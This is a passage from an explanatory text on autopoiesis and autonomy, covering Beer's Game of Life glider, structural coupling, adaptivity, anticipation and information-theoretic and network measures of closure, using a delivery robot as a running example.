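A network can appear closed even though its processes would continue without one another. In his honours thesis, *Biological Organisation and Viability*, Gaul (2025) objects that the original definition of autopoiesis allows such trivial cases. Di Paolo and Thompson's precariousness condition excludes them. In the formal version that Hirota and colleagues restate, the whole system could not exist if any of its enabling relations ceased to hold.

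Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, break precariousness down into three types of fragility. Roughly, systemic fragility means that the whole can fall apart, processual fragility that its processes can stop, and thermodynamic fragility that its materials can run down for lack of energy. They argue that each type depends on what is hardwired into a system from the outset and what emerges, since whatever emerges can disintegrate if nothing maintains it.

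They illustrate this with a glider in the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. The game takes place on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, an off-cell switches on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, and an on-cell stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on. Every other cell is off at the next step. A glider is a pattern of five on-cells that changes shape as it moves, travelling one cell diagonally every four steps.

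The cognitive scientist Randall Beer analysed the glider as an autopoietic system in *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004). He treats the rules as a simple physics and the cells as molecules. A process takes a cell and its eight neighbours as ingredients and produces the state of the central cell at the next step. It can switch the cell on or off, or keep it on or off. One process enables another when its product becomes one of the other's ingredients. For instance, a process that switches a cell on supplies an ingredient to the next processes in that cell and its eight neighbours.

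*An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis* (Beer, 2020) counts the seventeen off-cells around the glider's five on-cells as its boundary. The boundary separates the on-cells from outside influences. It also helps maintain them, because the off-cells are ingredients in the on-cells' processes.

The glider has 16 possible configurations, which differ in shape, orientation and handedness. Each configuration has 22 cells, with one process per cell, which makes 352 processes in total. *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, 2024) gives the full map, which has 5,912 links. The map covers every way a glider can continue in different surroundings, so no single glider goes through all of it at once. Thirty-two processes receive links but send none. They concern cells that the glider sheds as it moves, and Beer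 and colleagues place them outside the closed network, just as parcel delivery is outside the robot's.

The game also shows why closure needs precariousness. If every cell kept its state whatever its neighbours did, a square of on-cells could still appear closed to an investigator who drew links from products to ingredients as before, because each cell's unchanged state would count as an ingredient for its neighbours. But erasing one cell would not affect the others, whereas in Conway's game erasing a cell changes its neighbours' counts of on-cells and can destroy the whole pattern.

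Beer's *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014) divides disturbances into those that destroy a glider and those it survives. A boundary cell that touches two of the glider's on-cells stays off in empty surroundings, but an on-cell just outside the glider can give it a third on-neighbor and switch it on. Depending on what else is nearby, the result may be another of the glider's 16 configurations or a pattern that is no longer a glider.

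Beer and colleagues counted the possible arrangements of the glider and the two layers of cells around it, 78 cells in total. About 144 quadrillion arrangements contain a glider at the centre, and the glider survives the next step in about 183 trillion of them, or roughly one in 786.

This figure makes the glider look more fragile than it usually is, because it gives every arrangement equal weight, and in most arrangements about half of the surrounding cells are on. In the simulations in *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, grids with widely different starting densities settled at about 3% on-cells. A glider in a grid this sparse often has nothing near it. But at the start of the simulations, when the grid was still random, interactions with their surroundings destroyed almost all the gliders immediately.

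The limits on a glider's survival follow from its own network and the rules of the game. In many computer models, the programmer decides that an agent dies when a number called "energy" reaches zero. Beer and colleagues call this kind of limit extrinsic and the glider's kind intrinsic. Gaul adds that if the observer has fixed a model's organization in advance, that organization cannot, strictly speaking, disintegrate. An investigator who sees an artificial agent "die" should therefore check whether its organization disintegrated or the program just marked it as dead.

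Even an intrinsic limit involves a choice by the observer. Beer and colleagues count a pattern as destroyed if its organization is disrupted at all, and they point out that the limit would move if a pattern that recovered immediately still counted as the same individual. For example, if someone erases one cell of a block, a square of four on-cells, the other three switch it back on at the next step. Under the strict rule, the original block was destroyed and another replaced it, but under the lenient rule, the same block recovered.

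*Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020) reports Beer's finding that blocks also meet Maturana and Varela's conditions for self-production, as do blinkers, which are lines of three on-cells that flip back and forth. A block in empty surroundings never changes, but each of its four cells stays on only because the other three are on. The criterion is whether the parts depend on one another, and that dependence isn't always visible as movement or change.

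### Whether the robot is precarious

The robot's activities are precarious. If any of the five mapped dependencies fails, the other processes stop within a day or so. The battery is then flat, but the chips and windings are intact and the docking routine is still in memory, so someone can plug the robot in a month later and it will run again. Similarly, a person can blow out a candle and relight it.

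If an *E. coli* cell's membrane bursts, its contents drift apart and its enzymes break down, and more sugar won't revive it. But laboratories store *E. coli* in freezers for years, and the bacteria grow again after thawing. So a system that can survive a pause may still be precarious.

Freezing a bacterium stops its decay as well as its activity. At its normal temperature, a bacterium that has permanently stopped making proteins and repairing its membrane gradually falls apart, whereas a robot that stops on a warm pavement hardly changes in a month. The investigator should therefore carry out the fifth step of the test under normal working conditions, and check what happens to the parts as well as whether the activity stops.

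Someone might defend the robot by comparing it to a glider, which doesn't maintain the grid or the rules it depends on. By the same reasoning, the robot's loop of activities wouldn't have to maintain the hardware. The loop would then be the system, and when the battery ran flat, the loop would disappear and leave inert hardware behind, much as a broken glider leaves behind an ordinary grid.

This is a good objection, but the grid and the hardware contribute different things. The same grid supports gliders, blocks and countless other patterns, and none of its rules is specific to gliders. Once a glider has broken up, nothing on the grid preserves its organization. An engineer designed the robot's wiring and software to produce this particular loop, and the wiring and software preserve the loop's design after the activity stops, so the robot's organization is largely not precarious, even though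 its activity is. In Beer and Di Paolo's terms, the robot's organization seems to be mostly hardwired, whereas the glider's emerges.

The glider's map shows closure of processes but does not establish closure of constraints. Every process in the map takes exactly one step, and nothing in it corresponds to an organism's enzymes, which stay the same through many fast reactions while slower processes replace them.

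### Common mistakes

The easiest mistake is to leave out whoever maintains the system. A map of the robot over one week includes no technicians, because nothing breaks in that time. The investigator can find the omission by lengthening the time scale and asking what replaces each part when it wears out. If the map doesn't show what replaces a part, either the system doesn't maintain that part or the list of dependencies is incomplete. A claim that the robot runs itself "indefinitely" needs a map that covers years.

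Another mistake is to count any feedback as closure. Like the thermostat and heater, the robot's speed control is a feedback loop. A sensor measures wheel speed, and a controller adjusts the current to keep that speed steady. Speed and current affect each other, but if the sensor fails, the motor can still turn, only less smoothly. The sensor therefore regulates the motor's speed but doesn't enable the motor to run. An investigator can catch this mistake by disabling the process thought to support the other. If the other process continues with different values, the arrow between them represents influence rather than enablement.

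People also change the level of description halfway through, often without noticing. For example, "the computer runs the software and the software keeps the computer running" sounds like a loop, but "computer" first means chips and circuits and then means the activity of computing, since software doesn't manufacture chips. Splitting each process into finer ones exposes the mistake by turning the apparent loop into a one-way chain from the chips to the activity. Treating reactions 1 and 3 as a single process did the reverse, turning a chain into a loop.

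The last mistake is to choose the boundary to get the answer one wants. A company that sells delivery robots could include its repair crews and spare-parts factory and advertise a self-sustaining robot, but any closure found this way belongs to the larger system, not to the robot. A critic could draw the boundary around the motor alone and claim that the robot has no closure. A verdict is suspect if it changes with the boundary and the boundary was chosen only to produce it. Investigators can guard against this by writing down the boundary before they map any dependencies, then repeating the test with the boundary an opponent would choose.

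## Testing for structural coupling

The map of the delivery robot's dependencies shows which activities keep one another going, but it doesn't show whether the robot and the campus shape each other. Suppose the robot's software records which paths are crowded and plans later trips around them, while students who meet the robot every day get used to leaving a strip of pavement free. To judge whether this is structural coupling, an investigator can split the definition into four checks:

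1. The system and its environment interact repeatedly.
2. The interactions change the system's structure as well as its momentary state.
3. The interactions also change the environment.
4. The system's organization survives these changes.

A factory-calibrated kitchen scale lacks the repeated interaction that structural coupling requires. The calibration changed how the scale responds to every later weight, but it happened once, and the thousands of weighings since have not changed the scale.

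A pocket calculator interacts with its user without any change in structure. Each key changes the display, but once the user clears it, the calculator handles the next sum as it did when it was new. A thermostat has the same shortcoming, even though it changes its environment by warming the room. Its switch opens and closes, but always at the temperature somebody set.

A forecasting program that retrains every night on the day's weather changes its structure, but it isn't structurally coupled to the weather because its forecasts don't affect the weather. A sugar cube and the tea it sits in change each other, but they aren't structurally coupled either, because the cube doesn't survive.

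State and structure can be hard to distinguish. A number in the calculator's memory also affects later answers, though only when the user recalls it. Investigators should therefore say in advance what they will count as structure. In a simulated nervous system, the neurons' activity is usually the state, and the connection strengths, which change more slowly, are part of the structure. Investigators can then put two copies of the system with different histories in the same state and give them the same input. If the copies respond differently, their histories have changed their structure.

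To check whether a system has changed its environment, the investigator has to compare the environment with what would have happened anyway. If students leave the same strip free on paths where the robot never goes, the robot isn't the reason. To check that the organization has survived, the investigator can map the dependencies before and after the interactions and see whether the same closed loop is there. If a system has no closed loop, like the kitchen scale, the observer has to decide what counts as its organization, so finding that the organization survived proves little.

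All four checks must also concern the same system. Soto-Astorga and Letelier's *Anticipation and Structural Coupling* illustrates coupling with the bacteria that first released oxygen into the atmosphere. The gas poisoned much of the life around them, but later lineages came to depend on it. This is a good example of organisms changing their environment, but the structural changes happened to lineages over hundreds of millions of years, not to any single bacterium. Similarly, a company that releases a better robot each year is changing its product line, which doesn't show that any one robot has changed.

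### Bittorio and the glider

Varela, Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch gave a well-known toy example of structural coupling in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). Their Bittorio is a cellular automaton, like the Game of Life, but its cells form a ring instead of a grid. Each cell holds a 0 or a 1, and its next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, and a rule gives the next value for each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Left alone, the ring eventually repeats a pattern, which depends on its rule and its starting values.

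Varela and colleagues placed the ring in a soup of random 0s and 1s. When a cell touches a symbol in the soup, the symbol replaces the cell's value, and the rule then determines how the change affects the ring. One Bittorio changed its pattern after an odd number of perturbations at the same place but returned to its earlier pattern after an even number. To an observer, it seemed to pick odd-numbered sequences of perturbations out of the soup.

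This selectivity is easier to follow with a simpler rule. Suppose each cell takes whichever value is more common among itself and its two neighbours, and the whole ring starts at 0. If one cell touches a 1, it returns to 0 at the next step because both its neighbours are still 0. If two adjacent cells touch 1s at once, both stay at 1 because each has the other as a neighbour. A later 0 that lands on either cell wipes out the pair. The ring therefore keeps a trace of paired 1s but not of single 1s, although the rule contains no reference to pairs and nothing in the soup marks them as special.

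Bittorio interacts repeatedly with the soup, and if a lasting pattern counts as structure, its structure changes. But the soup is random, so which symbol the ring meets next doesn't depend on anything the ring has done. Its organization is also never at risk, because the programmer fixed the ring and its rule, and no symbol in the soup can break either.

Beer's glider has neither problem. The glider and its surroundings follow the same rules, so cells on each side affect cells on the other, and some encounters destroy the glider. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* maps how a glider reacts to each disturbance it can survive, then traces the paths along which the glider and its environment can keep perturbing each other.

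Beer (2019), in *Bittorio revisited*, worked out these histories completely for very small Game of Life universes. He described the glider and its environment with separate interaction graphs, which show how each can change under the influence of the other. Each graph allows many sequences of changes, but an actual history has to fit both. For example, the surroundings a glider meets at one step must be ones that the previous step could have produced. Beer used these mutual constraints to derive the set of possible "glider lives". The universes have to be small because the number of states grows quickly with grid size. A 5 by 5 grid has about 34 million states, and a 10 by 10 grid has more than 10³⁰.

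Beer also located these lives in the map of all the states of the universe, in which every state leads to exactly one next state. The same events can therefore be correctly described either as a glider and its environment perturbing each other, with neither determining what the other does, or as a single system following a fixed path, with nothing to be coupled to. Coupling appears only when an observer divides the grid into two parts, and the glider's closed network is a reason to divide it at the glider's boundary rather than down the middle.

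However, the glider has only 16 configurations, so apart from its position, it can hold at most four bits of information about its history.

### A robot with inverted vision

In *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000), Di Paolo built a system whose history could affect it more. His model was a small-scale version of an experiment from the early 1960s in which a person wore glasses that distorted his vision and gradually adapted to them. Di Paolo used an evolutionary algorithm to produce simulated robots that approached a series of lights while keeping the activity of their neurons within set bounds. Following Ashby, he made the neural connections start changing whenever a neuron's activity went out of bounds.

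Di Paolo then swapped the robots' left and right vision. The robots could no longer find the lights, and in most cases their neurons went out of bounds, which set off changes in their connections. After long periods of poor performance, the robots approached the lights again. They also eventually adapted when Di Paolo drastically altered the strength of their sensors and motors. Evolution had selected these robots only for their performance with normal vision, not for adapting to the inversion.

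In 2010, Santos, Husbands and Froese, in *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes to Cope with Different Environmental Conditions*, reported a smaller version with three neurons. Evolution chose one of four rules for each connection. Under one of them, the strength *w* of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i* changed by

Δ*w* = δ · η · *p* · *z*ⱼ · *z*ᵢ

Here *z*ⱼ and *z*ᵢ are the outputs of the two neurons, η is the rate of change, and δ is a damping factor that keeps the strength between −8 and 8. The factor *p* is zero as long as the activity of neuron *i*, minus a fixed bias, stays between −2 and 2, so a connection that follows this rule changes only when the neuron it feeds is outside that range.

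Santos and colleagues swapped the robot's sensors back and forth every 250 seconds in a 15,000-second simulation. After the first swap, the robot mostly turned on the spot. Its performance with inverted vision improved over roughly the first 10,000 seconds, and it then reached the light with either sensor arrangement.

This recovery is less surprising than the one in 2000, because the scoring rewarded robots for doing badly with inverted vision in the first half of their lives and well in the second. The robot's internal changes are more useful for testing. With normal vision, it approached the light successfully throughout, but the pattern of neural activity behind this behaviour changed, so watching the behaviour alone would not have revealed the change in structure.

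After adapting, the robot could also switch between normal and inverted vision without its neurons going out of bounds. The early switches had changed its connections until they suited both arrangements, and later switches mainly changed its state. A system can thus change structurally at first and then cope with the same events with little further structural change, so the result of a test depends on when the investigator runs it.

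These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. They show that a simple mechanism can restore lost behaviour, but the robots were simulated and their environment contained almost nothing except lights. In the 2010 version, the program moved the light after the robot had stayed near it for 50 seconds, so the robot had very little effect on its environment.

Another limitation is that the designers chose the bounds, and a neuron that crosses them doesn't break down. Keeping activity within bounds doesn't guarantee light-seeking either, since a robot could in principle sit still with all its neurons in bounds. In Di Paolo's robots, neural stability and light-seeking went together because evolution had selected for both.

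### Why coupling is not enough

In 1665, Christiaan Huygens noticed that two pendulum clocks hung from the same beam fall into a common rhythm. Each swing shakes the beam a little and nudges the other pendulum. The clocks are coupled in the physicist's sense, but nobody would conclude that either is autonomous.

The four checks exclude the clocks, because the nudges change the timing of the swings but not the pendulums' length or weight. A leather boot is no more autonomous than a clock, but the checks don't exclude a boot and the foot inside it, because the two reshape each other and both survive.

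Coupling also doesn't show which side is the agent. In *Inter- and En- activism*, Bickhard (2016) describes two abstract machines, each receiving the other's outputs as its inputs. He treats one as the system and the other as its environment, but swapping these labels would not change the exchange of signals. A bacterium and the broth around it also affect each other, yet only the bacterium is a candidate agent. Enactive researchers have tried to capture this difference with two further conditions, adaptivity and the agent's own modulation of its coupling.

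### Adaptivity

Di Paolo's *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005) addresses a gap in the theory of autopoiesis. A cell either continues to produce itself or it doesn't, so self-production alone gives no reason to call one situation worse for the cell than another if it survives both. Adaptivity provides a reason, because an adaptive system distinguishes changes that move it towards the limits of its survival from those that move it away, and acts to slow or reverse the dangerous ones before it reaches those limits.

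Bickhard makes a similar distinction between a candle flame and a bacterium. A flame helps to keep itself burning, but it can do nothing else when the wax runs low. A bacterium keeps swimming while the sugar concentration rises. If the concentration falls, it stops, tumbles and sets off again. Bickhard calls this recursive self-maintenance, because the bacterium stays self-maintaining by switching between activities. It is also an example of adaptivity, since the bacterium responds to a falling concentration long before it starves.

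To test a machine for adaptivity, an investigator can push it slowly towards a known limit and see whether its behaviour changes before it reaches that limit. The delivery robot seems to pass, because it heads for the charging station before its battery is empty. But an engineer may have programmed it to do this at a fixed 20% charge, and it will be stranded if the battery ages until 20% is no longer enough to reach the station. A robot that raised its threshold after nearly running out of charge several times would be more adaptive.

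The robots with inverted vision are harder to judge. Their connections changed only after a neuron had gone out of bounds, which seems too late. But Santos and colleagues explain that Ashby distinguished variables that can be lethal, such as blood oxygen, from variables that only signal an approaching threat, such as heat on the skin. If the neural variables were of the second kind, going out of bounds could be an early warning. However, no amount of neural instability could destroy these robots, so there was no threat to warn of.

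Adaptivity therefore depends on precariousness, because a system can't act to avoid its own breakdown unless it can break down, and on closure, because what counts as a breakdown depends on the organization the system has to maintain. For the delivery robot, only the loop of activities would break down.

### Who modulates the coupling?

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and the cognitive scientist Marieke Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), require an agent to be an individual distinct from its surroundings, to modulate its own coupling with them, and to do so according to norms that come from its own organization. A simple model shows what modulation adds. Let *x* describe the system and *y* the environment:

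d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + *k*(*y* − *x*)

d*y*/d*t* = *g*(*y*) + *k*(*x* − *y*)

The functions *f* and *g* describe what each side would do alone, and *k* is how strongly each affects the other. If *k* is zero, the two sides are independent. Pendulum clocks are more complicated than this, but the beam they share plays a similar role to *k*, and neither clock adjusts it. But a person constantly changes her coupling with her surroundings by closing her eyes, turning her head or walking away.

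Barandiaran and colleagues had difficulty saying whether the system or its environment causes the modulation. If *k* depends on *x*, the system appears to cause it. But *x* depends on *y*, so every change in *k* also has causes in the environment. For example, when someone shuts her eyes against a bright light, both the light and her nervous system contribute to the movement.

Tracing the source of energy doesn't show whether an agent or its environment controls a behavior. A gull can soar on a rising wind that supplies nearly all the energy, while the gull controls its flight by adjusting its wings. Checking whether the agent or the environment changed first doesn't show this either. A bacterium tumbles after the sugar concentration falls, but tumbling is still something the bacterium does.

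A better test is to vary either the system or its environment while holding the other constant. Bacteria without working sugar sensors don't adjust their tumbling to the same fall in concentration. The difference must come from the bacteria, because their surroundings are the same. An engineer can test a machine in the same way, by keeping the environment fixed and disabling the part that supposedly does the modulating.

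This locates the mechanism of control but doesn't show that the control serves the system. An automatic camera opens its aperture in dim light, and disabling its light meter would stop it from doing so. But the camera modulates its coupling with the scene to expose the photograph correctly, which does nothing to maintain the camera. A muscle spasm starts inside the body and changes the body's coupling with its environment, but it isn't an action. The third requirement, that the norms come from the agent's own organization, is meant to exclude both cases.

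Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, places closure first for this reason. He defines a cognitive system's identity by its operational closure, then asks how that identity enables the system to regulate its interactions by a norm. He also considers whether habits could form identities of their own beyond the organism. If they can, a robot with sensorimotor closure might modulate its coupling to preserve its web of habits.

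### Coupling as anticipation

An adaptive system acts before it is in serious trouble. Soto-Astorga and Letelier argue that this is a response to the future, and that structural coupling is the process through which an organism comes to anticipate its environment. They take their concept of anticipation from Rosen. In a reactive system, the next state follows from past states and a set of parameters. An anticipatory system contains a model of something else, usually part of its environment, and the model runs faster than the thing it models. The system changes its present behavior based on the model's predictions, which helps preserve some property of the system.

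Soto-Astorga and Letelier find each of these elements in a living cell. The model is the network of signalling and gene regulation, and the property it preserves is the cell's organization. Signalling takes milliseconds to seconds and gene regulation takes minutes, whereas the environmental regularities the cell is coupled to change over minutes, hours or longer. They conclude that the network runs ahead of the environment.

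They change one part of Rosen's theory. Rosen tested a prediction by comparing it with the later state of an environment that develops independently. An organism, however, helps to produce the environment it will meet. Soto-Astorga and Letelier therefore describe a loop:

*s*(*t* + *h*) = σ(μ(π(*s*(*t*)), *m*(*t*)))

When the organism is in sensory state *s* at time *t*, its regulatory network selects the action π(*s*). The function μ gives the effect of that action on the environment *m*, and σ gives the resulting sensory state after an interval *h*. The organism is structurally coupled when this loop has stable recurrent patterns that preserve the organism's organization. A state that the loop maps to itself is called a fixed point.

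A path across a lawn is an everyday example. People walk where the grass is worn, and their walking keeps it worn. If builders put a fence across the path, the pattern breaks down and people have to find another way. For organisms, Soto-Astorga and Letelier call this kind of recovery re-coupling, which an observer would describe as learning. They leave open when such fixed points exist and whether they are unique or stable.

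Soto-Astorga and Letelier's argument from speed seems incomplete. A thermometer that responds in a second is much faster than the weather, but it follows the temperature without predicting it. They recognize part of this problem when they say that a falling rock doesn't anticipate, even though its next positions are also settled in advance. They answer that an organism's choice of action depends on a network that has already run ahead of the environment. But a difference in speed doesn't prove that the network has done this, since it must also carry information about what is coming.

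Suppose a gut bacterium always meets sugar A shortly before sugar B, and A alone makes it start producing the enzymes for B. This would be a good case of anticipation. An investigator could test for it by supplying A without B. This bacterium would produce enzymes it didn't need, whereas one that merely reacted to B would not produce them.

This is compatible with Maturana's principle that a system responds only from its present structure. The cell produces the enzymes because of its present structure, which results from its ancestors' history. The future event doesn't cause the response, and Soto-Astorga and Letelier don't claim that it does. Maturana would probably add that only an observer who knows that B usually follows A can call the response anticipation. Soto-Astorga and Letelier accept that this applies to any table of probabilities linking signals to actions, but insist that the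 model itself is a real process in the cell.

The experiment with the two sugars gives some support to the claim that coupling and anticipation coincide, because it shows something about the cell that can't be predicted just from the principle that every response comes from present structure. That principle is also true of a thermometer, so it can't be used to distinguish a system that prepares for what usually comes next from one that follows what is already there. But the claim could hold for organisms at most, since a worn boot fits its owner's foot because of their shared history without anticipating anything.

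Soto-Astorga and Letelier also claim that current AI systems are reactive and that a reactive system can only respond to its inputs, not help create its environment. This is too strong as a general claim, since even a thermostat changes the temperature it will measure next. A delivery robot could also simulate where pedestrians will be in three seconds, finish the calculation in a tenth of a second and slow down in advance. That appears to meet Rosen's requirement for a model that runs faster than the world. Soto-Astorga and Letelier would reject this example because they hold that no computation corresponds physically to the dynamics of an environment. Their objection applies to all computers, regardless of how the robot and the pedestrians interact.

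## Measuring closure and autonomy with numbers

A map of dependencies shows whether a robot's activities form a loop, but not whether one robot is more autonomous than another or whether a software update made a robot less autonomous. Researchers have proposed numerical scores for these comparisons. Most come from information theory and depend on how well a system's present state predicts its next state, and on how much the environment adds to that prediction. An investigator can calculate them from recordings of the system and its surroundings without knowing how the system works, which makes them easy to apply but also causes most of their problems.

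### Four quantities

The mutual information between two variables X and Y, written I(X;Y), is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. I(X;Y|Z) is how much knowing X or Y reduces uncertainty about the other when Z is already known.

Nils Bertschinger, Eckehard Olbrich, Nihat Ay and Jürgen Jost developed the best-known measures of this kind in 2006 and 2008. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, write them for a single time step. If S is the system's state now, S′ its next state and E the environment's state now, the measures are:

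- **Self-prediction**, I(S′;S), is how much the system's present state reveals about its next one.
- **Self-prediction given the environment**, I(S′;S|E), is how much the system's present state adds for someone who already knows the environment.
- **The leak**, I(S′;E|S), is how much the environment adds for someone who already knows the system. A system with a leak of zero is informationally closed.
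- **Non-trivial closure**, I(S′;E) − I(S′;E|S), is what the environment reveals about the system's next state, minus the leak. It is high when the environment predicts the system well but tells an observer nothing that the system's own state doesn't.

Non-trivial closure excludes systems that are closed only because they are independent of their surroundings. Biehl and Kanai (2020) explain in *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter* that the concept's inventors hoped it would detect when a system models its environment, even if nobody can find an explicit model inside the system.

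There are two kinds of self-prediction because the right measure of autonomy depends on whether the system influences the environment, the environment influences the system, or both. *Autonomy* (2008) says that an investigator should take the environment into account when the system can't influence it, and ignore it when the system fully controls it. When influence runs both ways, the investigator can't tell from the data how much of the self-prediction to attribute to the system and how much to the environment. Non-trivial closure equals the difference between the two kinds of self-prediction, so it also measures how much the choice between them changes the result.

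### Four one-bit systems

In each of the following four examples, the system and its environment have two equally likely states each. A weathervane can point east or west, and every hour it takes the direction the wind has just had, while the wind changes at random. A coin lies sealed in a box after a single toss, and its environment is an unrelated coin outside. A wall switch, set at random and untouched since, controls a lamp. A second lamp has a button that toggles it between on and off, and a passer-by presses the button or doesn't, at random.

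| System | Rule for the next state | Self-prediction | Self-prediction given the environment | Leak | Non-trivial closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weathervane, with the wind as environment | Copy the environment | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sealed coin, with an unrelated coin as environment | Stay the same | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Untouched switch, with its lamp as environment | Stay the same, while the environment always matches | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
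| Push-button lamp, with the presses as environment | Exclusive-or: change if the environment is "press" | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The weathervane and the sealed coin both have a non-trivial closure of zero, the weathervane because the wind determines everything it does and the coin because nothing outside the box affects it. The leak differs between them, so an investigator should always report it alongside non-trivial closure.

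The coin also gets the maximum score on both kinds of self-prediction, although it only stays in the same state. Bertschinger (2009), in *Autonomy*, reports a close relationship between autonomy and memory. The relationship is so close that these measures would also rate a hard disk stored in a drawer as very autonomous.

The switch and its lamp both score 1 for non-trivial closure. Because the two always match and neither changes, all the numbers stay the same if the investigator calls the lamp the system and the switch the environment. The measure therefore doesn't distinguish the controller from the thing it controls. To tell them apart, someone has to intervene. For instance, flipping the switch changes the lamp, but unscrewing the bulb leaves the switch where it was. *Autonomy* proposes a "causal" version of the measure for cases where the investigator knows how the parts interact. *How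 causal analysis can reveal autonomy in models of biological systems* (Marshall, Kim and colleagues, 2017) also uses causal analysis to look for autonomy.

*Towards designing artificial universes for artificial agents under interaction closure* (Biehl, Salge and Polani, 2014) uses the formula for the leak to measure how far one process controls another, but calls the result "apparent control" because real control would require a direct causal influence.

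To predict whether the push-button lamp will be on next, an observer needs to know both whether someone pressed the button and whether the lamp is on now. Neither fact helps without the other. An investigator who looked only for a correlation between the presses and the lamp's next state would find none, and might conclude that the lamp was isolated. The leak is 1 bit, which correctly shows that it isn't. Non-trivial closure is negative because the press is informative only to someone who already knows the lamp's current state.

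Information theorists call this synergy, and it also makes it unclear how to divide the credit between the system and its environment. In a 2006 working paper, Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues recommended measuring autonomy by self-prediction given the environment whenever the system can't influence its environment. The 2008 version also required that the system and environment not interact synergistically. Without this second condition, the lamp would score a full bit of autonomy even though a passer-by keeps switching it.

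Non-trivial closure is high when the system and its environment carry the same information. Krakauer and colleagues seem to get this the wrong way round in one passage, where they expect it to be high when an individual and its environment have "complex synergistic relationships", as in a colony of organisms. Exclusive-or, which they give as the standard example of synergy, has the lowest score in the table.

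### How much history to include

Each of the four systems involves a single step, but the original definition of non-trivial closure uses the environment's whole past. Choosing between one step and the whole past can reverse the result. Biehl and Kanai studied a device that keeps a tally of random outcomes. They chose it because a standard method of Bayesian inference needs only such a tally to learn the odds, so this device models its environment if anything does.

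For a fair coin, non-trivial closure under their formula equals the uncertainty of the tally minus the uncertainty of one toss. The score is 0 after one toss, 0.5 bits after two and about 3.4 bits after a hundred, and it keeps growing without limit. The leak stays at 1 bit throughout because the tally never predicts the next toss, so the device never becomes closed even though its closure score keeps rising.

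If the investigator uses only the latest toss, the same device scores about −0.99 after a hundred tosses, almost as low as the push-button lamp. Each toss changes the tally, but an observer can hardly infer that toss from the new tally. The device therefore appears to have an excellent model of its environment when the investigator uses the full history, but a very poor one when the investigator uses a single step.

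A system's past states can also show that it isn't closed, even if nobody has measured its environment. Krakauer and colleagues prove that if a system is informationally closed, its earlier states can't improve a prediction of its future that already uses its present state. They assume that the present states of the system and environment together contain everything relevant to what happens next. Suppose a robot stores its map on an outside server, clears its own memory and later downloads the map again. While its memory is clear, its earlier states help predict what the memory will contain after the download, even for someone who knows the robot's full present state. The robot therefore can't be informationally closed, and an investigator can establish this from the robot's own logs, without any data from the server.

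### Choosing the boundary by calculation

The earlier tests rely on the investigator to choose a boundary, whereas Krakauer and colleagues want to calculate it. They start with a small set of variables and add others one at a time. If self-prediction rises and the leak falls, the new variable probably belongs to the individual. When adding more variables changes neither measure, they have reached the individual's boundary.

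A higher score for a larger system isn't impressive by itself, since they also prove that neither kind of self-prediction can fall when the system grows. The weathervane alone, for example, has a self-prediction of 0 and a leak of 1. If the investigator counts the wind as part of the system, self-prediction rises to 1 bit, because the wind's current direction predicts the vane's next direction, and the leak drops to 0, because no measured variable remains outside. Under the rule, the weathervane and the wind are then one individual. The procedure has usefully detected that the vane reliably follows the wind, but the vane does nothing to sustain the wind.

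The procedure also assumes that the system consists of the same variables throughout. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, argues that this is too restrictive. For example, a glider in the Game of Life soon leaves any fixed patch of cells used to define it. Biehl instead looks for patterns across space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. This definition can follow a moving pattern, but he notes that soap bubbles also satisfy it.

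### Counting loops

Information measures ignore how a system's parts depend on one another. A score for the dependency map itself might do better, and Battle (2020), in *The Natural Connectivity of Autonomous Systems*, proposes one. To calculate it, an investigator writes the map as a matrix, with a 1 wherever an arrow runs from one item to another and a 0 elsewhere. If the matrix has *n* eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ, the natural connectivity is

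ln[(e^λ₁ + e^λ₂ + … + e^λₙ) / *n*]

The score is based on a count of the routes that lead from a process back to itself. A route of *k* steps has a weight of 1/*k*!, so short loops matter far more than long ones. In a loop of three processes, each process has one route of zero steps, one of three, one of six and so on. The average weighted count per process is therefore 1 + 1/3! + 1/6! + …, or about 1.168, and the score is the natural logarithm of this average, about 0.155. A chain without loops has only the routes of zero steps, so its average is 1 and its score is 0.

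Battle applied the measure to a simulation of ELSIE, a light-seeking robot that the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built in 1948. ELSIE explores, approaches light, turns away from very bright light, wriggles free of obstacles and recharges. Battle recorded its behaviour as strings of letters, with one letter for each activity, and looked for a small network of hidden states that could produce every string. His program started with arrows between all the states and removed them at random, keeping only those needed to reproduce the recorded behaviour or keep the network connected. From 1,000 attempts, it selected the network with the highest natural connectivity. This network had six states and included the cycle in which ELSIE circles a lamp.

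He concludes that higher natural connectivity makes a robot's behaviour more robust. Battle (2019), in a conference version of the same work, also reports that networks with higher scores tend to learn the observed behaviour better. Both results make sense because a network with many loops has alternative routes when one is unavailable.

The score measures operational closure less well, because an arrow in Battle's networks means that one state can follow another, not that one process enables another. A traffic light that goes from green to amber to red and back to green also scores 0.155, even though its green light does nothing to maintain its red one.

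Applying the formula to a map of enabling relations doesn't solve the problem either. The delivery robot's four-process loop scores about 0.226. If the map also includes the sugar delivery and the yeast, the score rises to about 0.263, even though the yeast does nothing for the robot. The formula adds up loops whether or not they support each other. Battle rejects networks that aren't connected, but this would exclude the combined network of robot and yeast only if "connected" means that arrows lead both ways. The formula also gives long loops very low scores, although the loops that sustain a cell are often long. Two processes that enable each other score 0.434, while a loop of ten scores less than a millionth.

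### Networks that avoid stimulation

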